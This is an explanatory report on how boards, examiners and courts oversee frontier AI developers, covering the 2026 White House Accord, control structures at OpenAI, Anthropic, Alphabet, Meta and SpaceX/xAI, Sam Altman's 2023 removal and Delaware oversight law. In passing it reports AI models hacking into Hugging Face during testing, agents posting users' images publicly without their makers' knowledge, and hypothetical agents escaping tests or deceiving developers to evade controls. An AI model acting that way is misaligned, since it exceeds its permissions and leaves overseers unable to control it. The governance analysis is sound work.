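# Board Oversight and Accountability of Frontier AI Developers

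## What has to be overseen, and who can do it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some of their models can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software, and the developers also test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They keep much of what they learn private, partly because publishing it would do damage. Someone other than the company's managers still has to check how they handle these dangers. The board of directors is the first candidate, and outside examiners, governments and courts can do part of the work.

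### Directors, managers and owners

A board of directors is the group with the highest authority in a company, and shareholders normally elect its members. The directors appoint the chief executive, can dismiss them if things go badly, and approve the company's largest decisions. Management, meaning the chief executive and the staff below, runs the company from day to day. At a frontier developer, managers choose the training methods, run the tests and prepare the launch, while the board decides how much risk the company will take and checks whether management stays within that limit.

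Directors who start running the company themselves lose the independence they need to judge it. Jay D. Miller, who co-chairs a commission on the subject for the US directors' association NACD (2026), says that the board's role "cannot drift to execution". Keeping oversight separate from management is harder at frontier AI developers than in most industries. Management normally handles product launches, but launching a model that can break into computer systems may be the riskiest thing the company does all year.

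Most directors of a large American company have their main job elsewhere and meet a handful of times a year, so they divide the work among committees, such as an audit committee for the accounts or a safety committee for the safety and security of the models. A committee has only the powers that the full board or the company's founding documents give it, so some can make decisions and others can only advise. An independent director is, roughly, one who doesn't work for the company or have significant dealings with it.

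A controlling shareholder is a person or body with enough votes to choose the board, and need not own most of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the votes at Meta through a class of stock that carries ten votes a share. Directors who displease a controlling shareholder can lose their seats, even if they are formally independent.

Overseers outside the company have narrower jobs. Financial auditors check the accounts, regulators enforce particular laws, and judges hear shareholders' lawsuits. After misconduct, a company may have to accept a compliance monitor, an outside person or firm that checks whether the company keeps to the terms of its settlement with the authorities. According to Governance Authority's *Independent Compliance Monitor*, some companies hire a monitor before any misconduct to test their controls. The nearest equivalent for AI models is the outside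 examiner, an organisation independent of the developer that assesses its models or practices. An embedded examiner does this inside the company, with access close to an employee's.

### Why the managers know more

Every board depends on management for most of its information. In a survey of more than 100 directors, which EIN Presswire published as *The Effective Board*, 72% ranked the quality and flow of that information among the three most important factors in a board's effectiveness, but only half listed it among their own board's three greatest strengths. Mondaq's *The Expanding Role Of The Board Of Directors In Compliance* cites a vendor's 2025 survey of nearly 1,000 risk and compliance professionals, in which only 64% said that their boards receive periodic compliance reports.

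The gap is wider at a frontier developer because nobody has rules comparable to accounting standards for measuring what an AI model can do. A bank's directors read accounts that follow rules outsiders wrote and thousands of accountants know. An AI developer has to test its model to find out what it can do, and the results depend on how hard the testers try, so a reassuring result may only reflect weak testing. The people best placed to judge the tests are usually those who designed them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the developer as both the creator and the primary assessor of its technology. The company may also have a model for months before anyone outside hears of it.

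There are also many incidents to oversee. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. OpenAI and three other developers have since disclosed further incidents. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. Outsiders have read accounts of a few, and only the companies can say whether those are typical.

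Managers don't always know what their company's models are doing. The opinion newsletter post *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, put users' images on public hosting sites without the company's knowledge. Directors who rely only on managers' reports would not have known either.

Publication narrows the gap between what insiders and outsiders know about most companies. Investors read audited accounts, reporters read court filings, and rivals take the products apart. A frontier developer can also publish a good deal, but a complete account of how a model broke out of its test environment would also serve as instructions for doing it again. The remaining option is to let a few people review the unpublished details on everyone else's behalf, and to give everyone else some reason to trust those reviewers.

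### Six kinds of restricted information

Restricted information is anything that a company or government limits to named people. Confidentiality covers at least six kinds of it, which differ in who is harmed by a leak and who may lift the restriction, though companies often treat them as one.

Trade secrets are commercially valuable information that a company takes care to hide, such as its training methods or a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. A leak hurts the company and its investors first, but it can also hurt the public if a thief removes the safeguards. The US government treats such theft as a national concern. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 refers to protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive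 action alert*, 2026).

Hazardous findings are results that would help someone do harm, for example an unpatched flaw in widely used software. The victims would be people outside the company who run that software. Companies can also restrict access to the model that finds the flaws. Anthropic gave access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding them, only to a small group of trusted partners such as technology companies and banks. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had added another 150 organisations.

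Security details describe how the company protects itself, including who can access the weights, how a test environment contains an agent, and where the monitoring has gaps. A leak helps thieves and hostile states get past these protections, which harms the company and anyone a stolen model could be used against. Descriptions of the monitoring could also end up in the training data of the models being monitored.

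Customer data is what users type, upload and receive. To measure how often people misuse a model, an examiner needs to look at real conversations. Some of those contain medical histories or a business's source code, and exposing them would harm the users.

Legally privileged advice is what lawyers tell a client in confidence, and courts will not normally force the client to hand it over. A typical example is a memo from counsel on whether the company had a duty to report an incident. If the memo leaks, opponents in court may try to use it against the company, which would also hurt shareholders. Voluntarily sharing privileged advice with an outsider can end the protection, so lawyers always have a reason to keep examiners away from anything they have worked on.

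Classified material is information that a government restricts by law for national security reasons. Suppose an intelligence agency concludes that a developer's model helps with a step in designing a nuclear weapon, and tells a few of the developer's staff who hold security clearances. A leak could expose the agency's sources or help a weapons programme. A director without a clearance cannot read the finding, even though it concerns the company's own model.

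The company can waive trade secrecy and legal privilege whenever it likes, but it cannot waive a government's classification and has only limited freedom to disclose its customers' private information. No one's consent makes it safe to publish hazardous findings. When the company says something is confidential, it is therefore useful to ask which kind of confidentiality applies.

One document can contain all six. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another firm's server, the incident report might identify the flaw that the agent exploited, the gap in the monitoring, the customer files it copied, the secret training method under test, counsel's view of the company's liability, and a warning from an intelligence agency. Almost nobody can read the report if the company puts the strictest label on all of it, but most directors and many examiners can read most of it if the company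 labels each part separately. The company usually chooses the labels, and an embarrassing fact will fit under several of them, so the company could use a label to withhold it.

### Three questions for any arrangement

The value of any oversight depends on what the overseer can see, what it can stop, and whom it can tell.

An overseer may see only a summary that managers wrote, or may be able to question staff, read raw logs and test the model directly. It also matters whether this happens before or after the decision. Some overseers can formally veto a training run or a release, while others have weaker powers, such as the ability to delay it or refuse a signature that others need. An overseer may be able to report concerns to the board, a regulator or the public, and may be free to do so, required to do so, or required to ask the company first.

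A financial auditor sees the company's books and can stop almost nothing the company does, but it can refuse to vouch for the accounts, and shareholders will learn that it refused. A reporter can inform the public but relies mostly on leaks. A controlling shareholder can stop nearly anything by replacing the board, but may know very little about the models.

The answers also conflict with one another. The more an overseer sees, the more damage a leak would do, and the harder the company will bargain over whom the overseer may tell. An examiner with full access who is bound to full confidentiality is useful only if someone who hears the findings has the power to act on them.

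### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Trump called the document "morally binding". He also said the companies understood that "they have to self-police" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

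The signatories promised four layers of control. The table lists the three questions beside the accord's text, nearly all of which ANI quoted in *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. In the accord, "alignment" roughly means whether a model does what its makers intend.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can stop | Whom it can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls on models, in training and in deployment | Capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; unintended hacking | No stated power, though the controls must keep models from hacking | The board committee |
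| 2. An internal team that checks the controls | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | No stated power, but a duty to ensure that someone fixes the problems | The board committee |
| 3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator | The same, with no stated terms of access | No stated power | The board committee |
| 4. An independent committee of the board | Reports from all of the above | No stated power, but the same duty to ensure repairs | Nobody named |

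The wording weakens the middle layers in two ways. First, the internal team both checks the controls and sees to their repair, so it could end up testing its own repairs. The text also does not require the team to be independent of the engineers who built the controls. Second, the outside examiner judges whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass.

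Opinions of the Accord differ widely. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* considers it important because it endorses the familiar principle that management should not be the only judge of its own controls. *Incumbent Advantage* counters that every signatory already operates all four layers, so the promise required nothing new of them. This objection has some merit, since several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators, as Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. But the Accord leaves room for a company to have a safety team and a board committee on paper and still get poor answers to all three questions.

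The accord contained no deadlines. Companies were to resolve problems "promptly", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, but no number of days was given. Some dates followed when officials met the signatories on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The date for the board committee is the least firm, as the companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance. At a company without such a committee already at work, managers could therefore choose the auditor and agree the scope of the audit before the directors who are to receive its reports have met.

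The Accord does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not say who may carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A firm might even assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and stands to gain from strict rules on who may do them, but the text confirms the omission. Officials in Washington are also concerned with ideological independence. Eastland reports that administration officials distrusted the groups best suited to the work because of those groups' ideological leanings, and that many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. American stock exchanges have detailed tests of directors' independence, but the Accord includes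 no tests of independence.

Reports go to the board committee. The signatories say that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but they did not promise to share the examiners' findings with either group or with any government body. It is also unclear from the text whether findings reach the directors straight from the examiner or through the managers they concern. The US Justice Department asks about this when it evaluates a company's compliance programme. According to Mondaq, its guidance covers whether compliance staff report directly to the board, how often their chief meets the directors, and whether the board holds closed sessions with them.

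The largest gap is that the Accord doesn't clearly give the committee the power to halt work. The committee must "ensure" that the company fixes any problems, which it could read as permission either to hold a model back until they are fixed or to accept a plan to fix them after launch. Nobody outside the company can settle the matter under the Accord either, since, according to National Law Review, it creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue companies whose public promises mislead consumers, but a promise this vague is hard to break. A committee that wants to stop a training run or a release therefore needs that power from the company's founding documents or from the full board, and its members need some protection against whoever can remove them.

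## Who appoints and removes the directors

A board can oversee managers only as far as the people who appoint it allow. If the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, the directors supervise the person who decides whether they keep their seats.

Founders control the boards of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to avoid this by letting a body that exists for the public's benefit choose directors. Anthropic has combined the two approaches since it listed on the stock exchange in November 2026.

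### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In an October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose and affected people along with shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group after the restructuring, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and investors the other 47%. The Foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake, because it has special rights to appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time.

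Critics of the restructuring read the Foundation's removal right more narrowly. Not For Private Gain's *November update* says that only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, but that its right to remove them is "non-exclusive". If so, someone else may also be able to remove a director who sides with the Foundation against the investors.

The two boards consist mostly of the same people. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had eight directors, and all except Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), were also directors of the Group. In July the Foundation added two chief executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, to both boards. In September it added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board and to the SSC. Kolter and Christiano attend the Group's board meetings as non-voting observers. Unless someone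 has left, the Foundation therefore has eleven directors, nine of whom make up the Group's board.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sit on the Group's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, but it means that the Foundation can hardly act as a check on the Group's board, since those nine would be judging their own work. Christiano, who is not one of them, has been the most openly critical. A day after he joined, he warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

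### Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought that this legal form was not enough. It lets directors consider the public interest, but only shareholders can hold them to it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the body the company created to address this, which has places for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust holds a special share, Class T, that pays nothing and cannot vote on ordinary business, but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out the original plan, under which the number of directors the trustees elect would rise in steps from one to three out of five. The trust also receives advance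 notice of certain major decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

By October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them, but it did not have a working majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and (loops infers) Chris Liddell. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. Narasimhan had joined only in mid-April, so the trust's appointees had outnumbered the others for a few weeks at most.

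Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's filing created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust still elects a majority of the authorised board. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own together, carries 50.1% of the votes on all matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Members of the public buy Class A shares with one vote each. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and employees get shares with votes on a few specified matters.

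Dario Amodei shares control of the 50.1% with the other six founders. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. The company can issue any amount of new stock without diluting the founders' votes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the arrangement can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. A 450-day period then begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment. The trust would then keep its seats, and public shareholders would elect the rest of the board.

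NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei as CEO. A full set of trust-appointed directors could, since they would be a majority of the board. But he could remain a director, because the founders' votes would probably re-elect him.

It is harder to establish who can change or abolish the trust. An earlier charter let shareholders do so without the trustees' consent, and one route required 85% of the voting power, according to the Longterm Wiki. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no such override, and converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's agreement. But the agreement that governs the trust was still unpublished in early October and might contain another way to dissolve the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the listing documents that the founders can overrule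 the trust if the employees join them. If that is right, the trust is protected from outside investors, but the managers it is supposed to help supervise could still overrule it with the employees' support.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half of the votes, according to the company's annual filings. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the other two classes carry one vote or none. Page and Brin can outvote the other shareholders only if they vote together. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders on his own because he controls about 60% of the votes, though he owns about 13% of the company, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026).

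Elon Musk has the firmest control of all. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported in May that SpaceX had recently merged with xAI, so SpaceX's board now has ultimate oversight of xAI. Musk held 12.3% of SpaceX's ordinary Class A shares and 93.6% of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. That gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026).

In a letter to SpaceX, the investors' association CII (2026) objected that Class B shareholders elect, and can remove, 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. Elon Musk could therefore sell most of his stock and still choose most of the board, provided he kept more than half of the remaining Class B shares. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so he would have to vote for his own removal. According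 to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, this is unusual even among founder-controlled companies, whose boards normally keep at least the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive.

SpaceX and Anthropic are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, so they don't need a majority of independent directors. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists a SpaceX board that includes the finance chief, several venture capitalists and Donald Harrison, an executive at Google, which competes with xAI.

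| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Votes behind that choice | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of them (nine, after the appointments of July 2026) | Special rights, independent of its stake (26% in October 2025) | The Group's board |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses a majority (four of seven seats before the listing), and shareholders the rest | Class T for the trust's seats; seven founders jointly hold 50.1% for the others | The board |
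| Alphabet | Shareholders | Page and Brin together hold just over 50% | The board, whose members the two founders can replace |
| Meta | Shareholders | Zuckerberg holds about 60% | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Class B holders choose 51%, and all shareholders the rest | Musk held 85.1% in May 2026 | Class B holders, in practice Musk |

Founder control could help safety, because a founder who wants to delay a release can ignore investors who object. But directors who object to a release the founder wants can only argue, resign or go to court.

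### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The powers in the last column of the table matter only if a board can use them, as OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to do in November 2023. That board controlled the whole organisation and chose its own members. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. The six directors were Altman, the president Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were enough for any decision.

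The outside directors had come to believe that Altman was keeping things from them. Toner gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said that the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

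Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes two of the safety cases. In the first, Altman told the directors that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. In the second, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint board had approved the test. An outside director learned of it from an employee after a six-hour directors' meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

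Sutskever gave more detail in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. He testified that, at the outside directors' request, he had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo in a self-deleting form because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the problem disappear. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

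On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. They made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft got almost no warning. The directors gave the staff no examples of what Altman had concealed, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had never met.

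Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders might have taken over OpenAI, but the talks ended without a deal. On Sunday night the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many employees were acting out of loyalty, but they also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

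Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would come back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. According to Sutskever's testimony, executives had warned the directors that the company would fall apart without Altman, and Toner had replied that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible reading of the purpose of a charity whose stated duty was to humanity, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

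The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report. After examining more than 30,000 documents, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that the board removed him because trust had broken down, not because of concern about product safety or security. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published. Taylor and Summers later defended the ChatGPT launch in *The Economist*, arguing that it was a research project built on a model that had already been available for months.

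The summary deserves some weight, but the directors who commissioned the review got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. The summary's distinction between trust and safety is also less clear than it looks, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over a safety matter, for example if he misleads them about which features have passed a safety review.

### Whether money and talent wear these structures down

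A few weeks later, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that a company can write a social purpose into its charter and take away its investors' votes, but it still needs enormous amounts of capital and very scarce talent. The people who provide the capital and talent expect a return, and can press for it without a vote.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies an idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to OpenAI and Anthropic. Hart and Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for a problem with takeovers. Suppose a company refuses to do something profitable but harmful. A bidder who is willing to do it can pay more for the shares than they are worth under the current policy. Each small shareholder may prefer that the company keep refusing, but knows that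 one sale will not decide the outcome, and so sells. The takeover succeeds even if most shareholders dislike the change. The note expresses doubt that the two companies' unusual structures can resist this pressure.

In 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees put pressure on the board as a takeover bid would, without anyone having to buy shares. Each employee who signed the letter threatening to leave made it safer for others to sign. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the profit motive. OpenAI's later history partly supports this. The company once capped its investors' returns, but its 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares. It had also proposed ending the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, partly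 because they had the legal power to stand in its way.

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* replies that commercial success and the mission now advance together, because the Foundation still controls the business and its stake grows in value with it. The same stake gives the Foundation a reason to dislike an expensive delay, so this is at best a partial answer. Anthropic was more modest. When it announced its trust, it called the design an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others. It had let large majorities of shareholders amend the trust so that the company could correct mistakes in an untested design.

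Anthropic's new share classes are a stronger reply to the takeover argument. A bidder could buy every Class A share on the market and still not choose any directors, as long as the founders voted together and the trust kept its seats. The founders' extra votes were meant to help protect them from outside shareholders' pressure, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

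Suppliers and lenders can still press the company through their contracts, and a company that relies on them for its next training run has to consider what they want. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, in which Google invested about $10 billion and the chip maker Broadcom about $1 billion. Google had also agreed to provide up to $10 billion more later, subject to conditions, and Broadcom supplies computing equipment and offers to finance it.

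The founders also have a financial interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each holds between 241 and 245 million shares, including some options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away most of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive, though a larger fortune would also let them give more.

The trust has no obvious defence against a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI. If its directors dismissed Amodei, employees could threaten to leave, and Mowshowitz thinks they could also help the founders overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, so its directors may never dismiss Amodei.

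How much this should discourage other boards depends on why OpenAI's directors lost. If staff and investors would have sided with Altman whatever the evidence, no appointment rule could have saved the decision. But the directors also weakened their own position. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. The directors had no permanent successor ready and never showed staff a documented case against Altman. If they had recorded each misleading statement at the time and raised it with him, they would have had evidence to show employees the Monday after they fired him.

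## What the law requires of directors, and who can enforce it

OpenAI's former directors dismissed Altman because they believed he was withholding information from them. The law requires directors to try to obtain such information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties regardless of where the companies have their offices. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Texas law sets its directors' duties.

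### The duty of oversight

The duty of oversight requires directors to make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system and to respond to its warnings. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid heavy penalties over illegal payments to doctors. The judge thought the directors had probably done nothing wrong, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that news of such problems reaches them. Lawsuits that accuse directors of breaching this duty are called Caremark claims.

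In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions, Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule and made bad faith the test. Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Carelessness alone is not a breach. A breach is serious because, as Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) explains, a company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

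*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most critical to the business, which for an ice-cream maker include food safety. The trial took place only in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described it as the first completed Caremark trial and said the directors would probably win, although their testimony about the company's reporting had surprised the court.

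Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. According to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), a Delaware court found in 2021 that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, received no regular safety reports, and did not act after the first crash. The case settled for $237.5 million, payable to the company. Judge Zurn later recounted in *In Re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) that Boeing also agreed to create a safety committee, send it regular reports and appoint directors with relevant expertise.

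The *McDonald's* ruling (2023) extended the duty to officers, meaning senior managers, within their areas of responsibility. The case concerned a head of human resources accused of ignoring sexual harassment. At a frontier developer, the same reasoning could apply to a head of security who learns that an AI agent has escaped from a test and doesn't tell the board. Officers may be easier to sue than directors because they see more. According to Sidley (2026), in a September 2025 ruling about the bankrupt drug maker Teligent, the court dismissed claims that the directors had ignored warnings but allowed similar claims against two officers to proceed because of their internal communications. The court also let the trustee argue that the board had never set up an adequate reporting system.

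### Why most claims fail

Shareholders bring such a suit on the company's behalf, and the company receives any money they win. The board normally decides whether a company sues, so the shareholders must first show that the directors cannot judge the matter impartially, usually because the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The shareholders must show this with specific facts before they can question witnesses, and few succeed. Meta's shareholders brought an $8 billion claim over users' privacy to trial in July 2025, and the two sides settled on the second day. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, it was perhaps the first such trial of a public company's directors.

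The safety committee that Boeing created under its settlement later helped the company's directors defeat another lawsuit. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. Their complaint included 95 pages on reports to the board, which they called red flags that the directors had ignored. Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026, writing that Delaware law does not hold directors liable "merely because a general risk materialized". She noted that the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting and that the safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years.

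This protects conscientious boards, but it could also protect a board that listens to many reports and changes little. Boeing's directors had done more than listen, since they had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety (Skadden, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026). Yim, Cohen and Weiden think the ruling makes directors harder to sue (*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*).

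### Risky choices and broken laws

Courts have applied the duty chiefly to lawbreaking, which is a larger obstacle to using it against a frontier developer. Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed safety regulations. After hackers used the software maker SolarWinds to break into its customers' networks in 2020, shareholders accused its directors of neglecting cybersecurity. The court dismissed the claims because the complaint showed neither a violation of law nor bad faith. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) reports that the court in *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* (2026) said the duty concerns a company's internal compliance, and that shareholders cannot use it to attack a failed investment with hindsight.

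Courts have good reason to limit liability this way. Shareholders invest in companies so that they will take risks, and directors would become too cautious if judges punished every bad outcome. But the limit leaves a gap in accountability when the public bears most of the risk. Suppose directors read a careful report that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, discuss it for a day and lawfully approve the release. Even if a disaster follows, a Caremark claim against them would probably fail.

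Zurn's Boeing opinion leaves some room for a broader duty because it refers to warnings of "ongoing violations of law or a risk of serious corporate trauma", and the second phrase does not mention illegality. Stanford Law School argues that the safety and controllability of self-improving AI could count as critical to a company, as food safety did for Blue Bell, but adds that no court has said so. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026.

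A safety statute could close part of the gap by making some unsafe conduct illegal. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and give it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

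A developer therefore breaks the law if its framework promises a certain test before each release and it skips that test. Directors who learn of this and do nothing are in much the same position as directors who ignore a breach of aviation rules. The same is true if they learn that managers failed to report an incident they should have reported, and do nothing. But SB 53 still allows a company to release a dangerous model if its framework permits the release. The company writes the framework, so its lawyers can reduce the directors' legal exposure by promising less.

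SB 53's definition of an incident also has gaps. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might fall outside both categories. SB 53 therefore widens the duty of oversight mainly for broken promises and missing reports.

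Stanford Law School advises a company's chief lawyer to present the control of self-improving AI to the board as a matter of compliance and safety rather than business risk. Doing so would make it harder for directors to claim later that they hadn't understood the warning, but it would not make a lawful risk unlawful.

### Two incident reports and no recorded response

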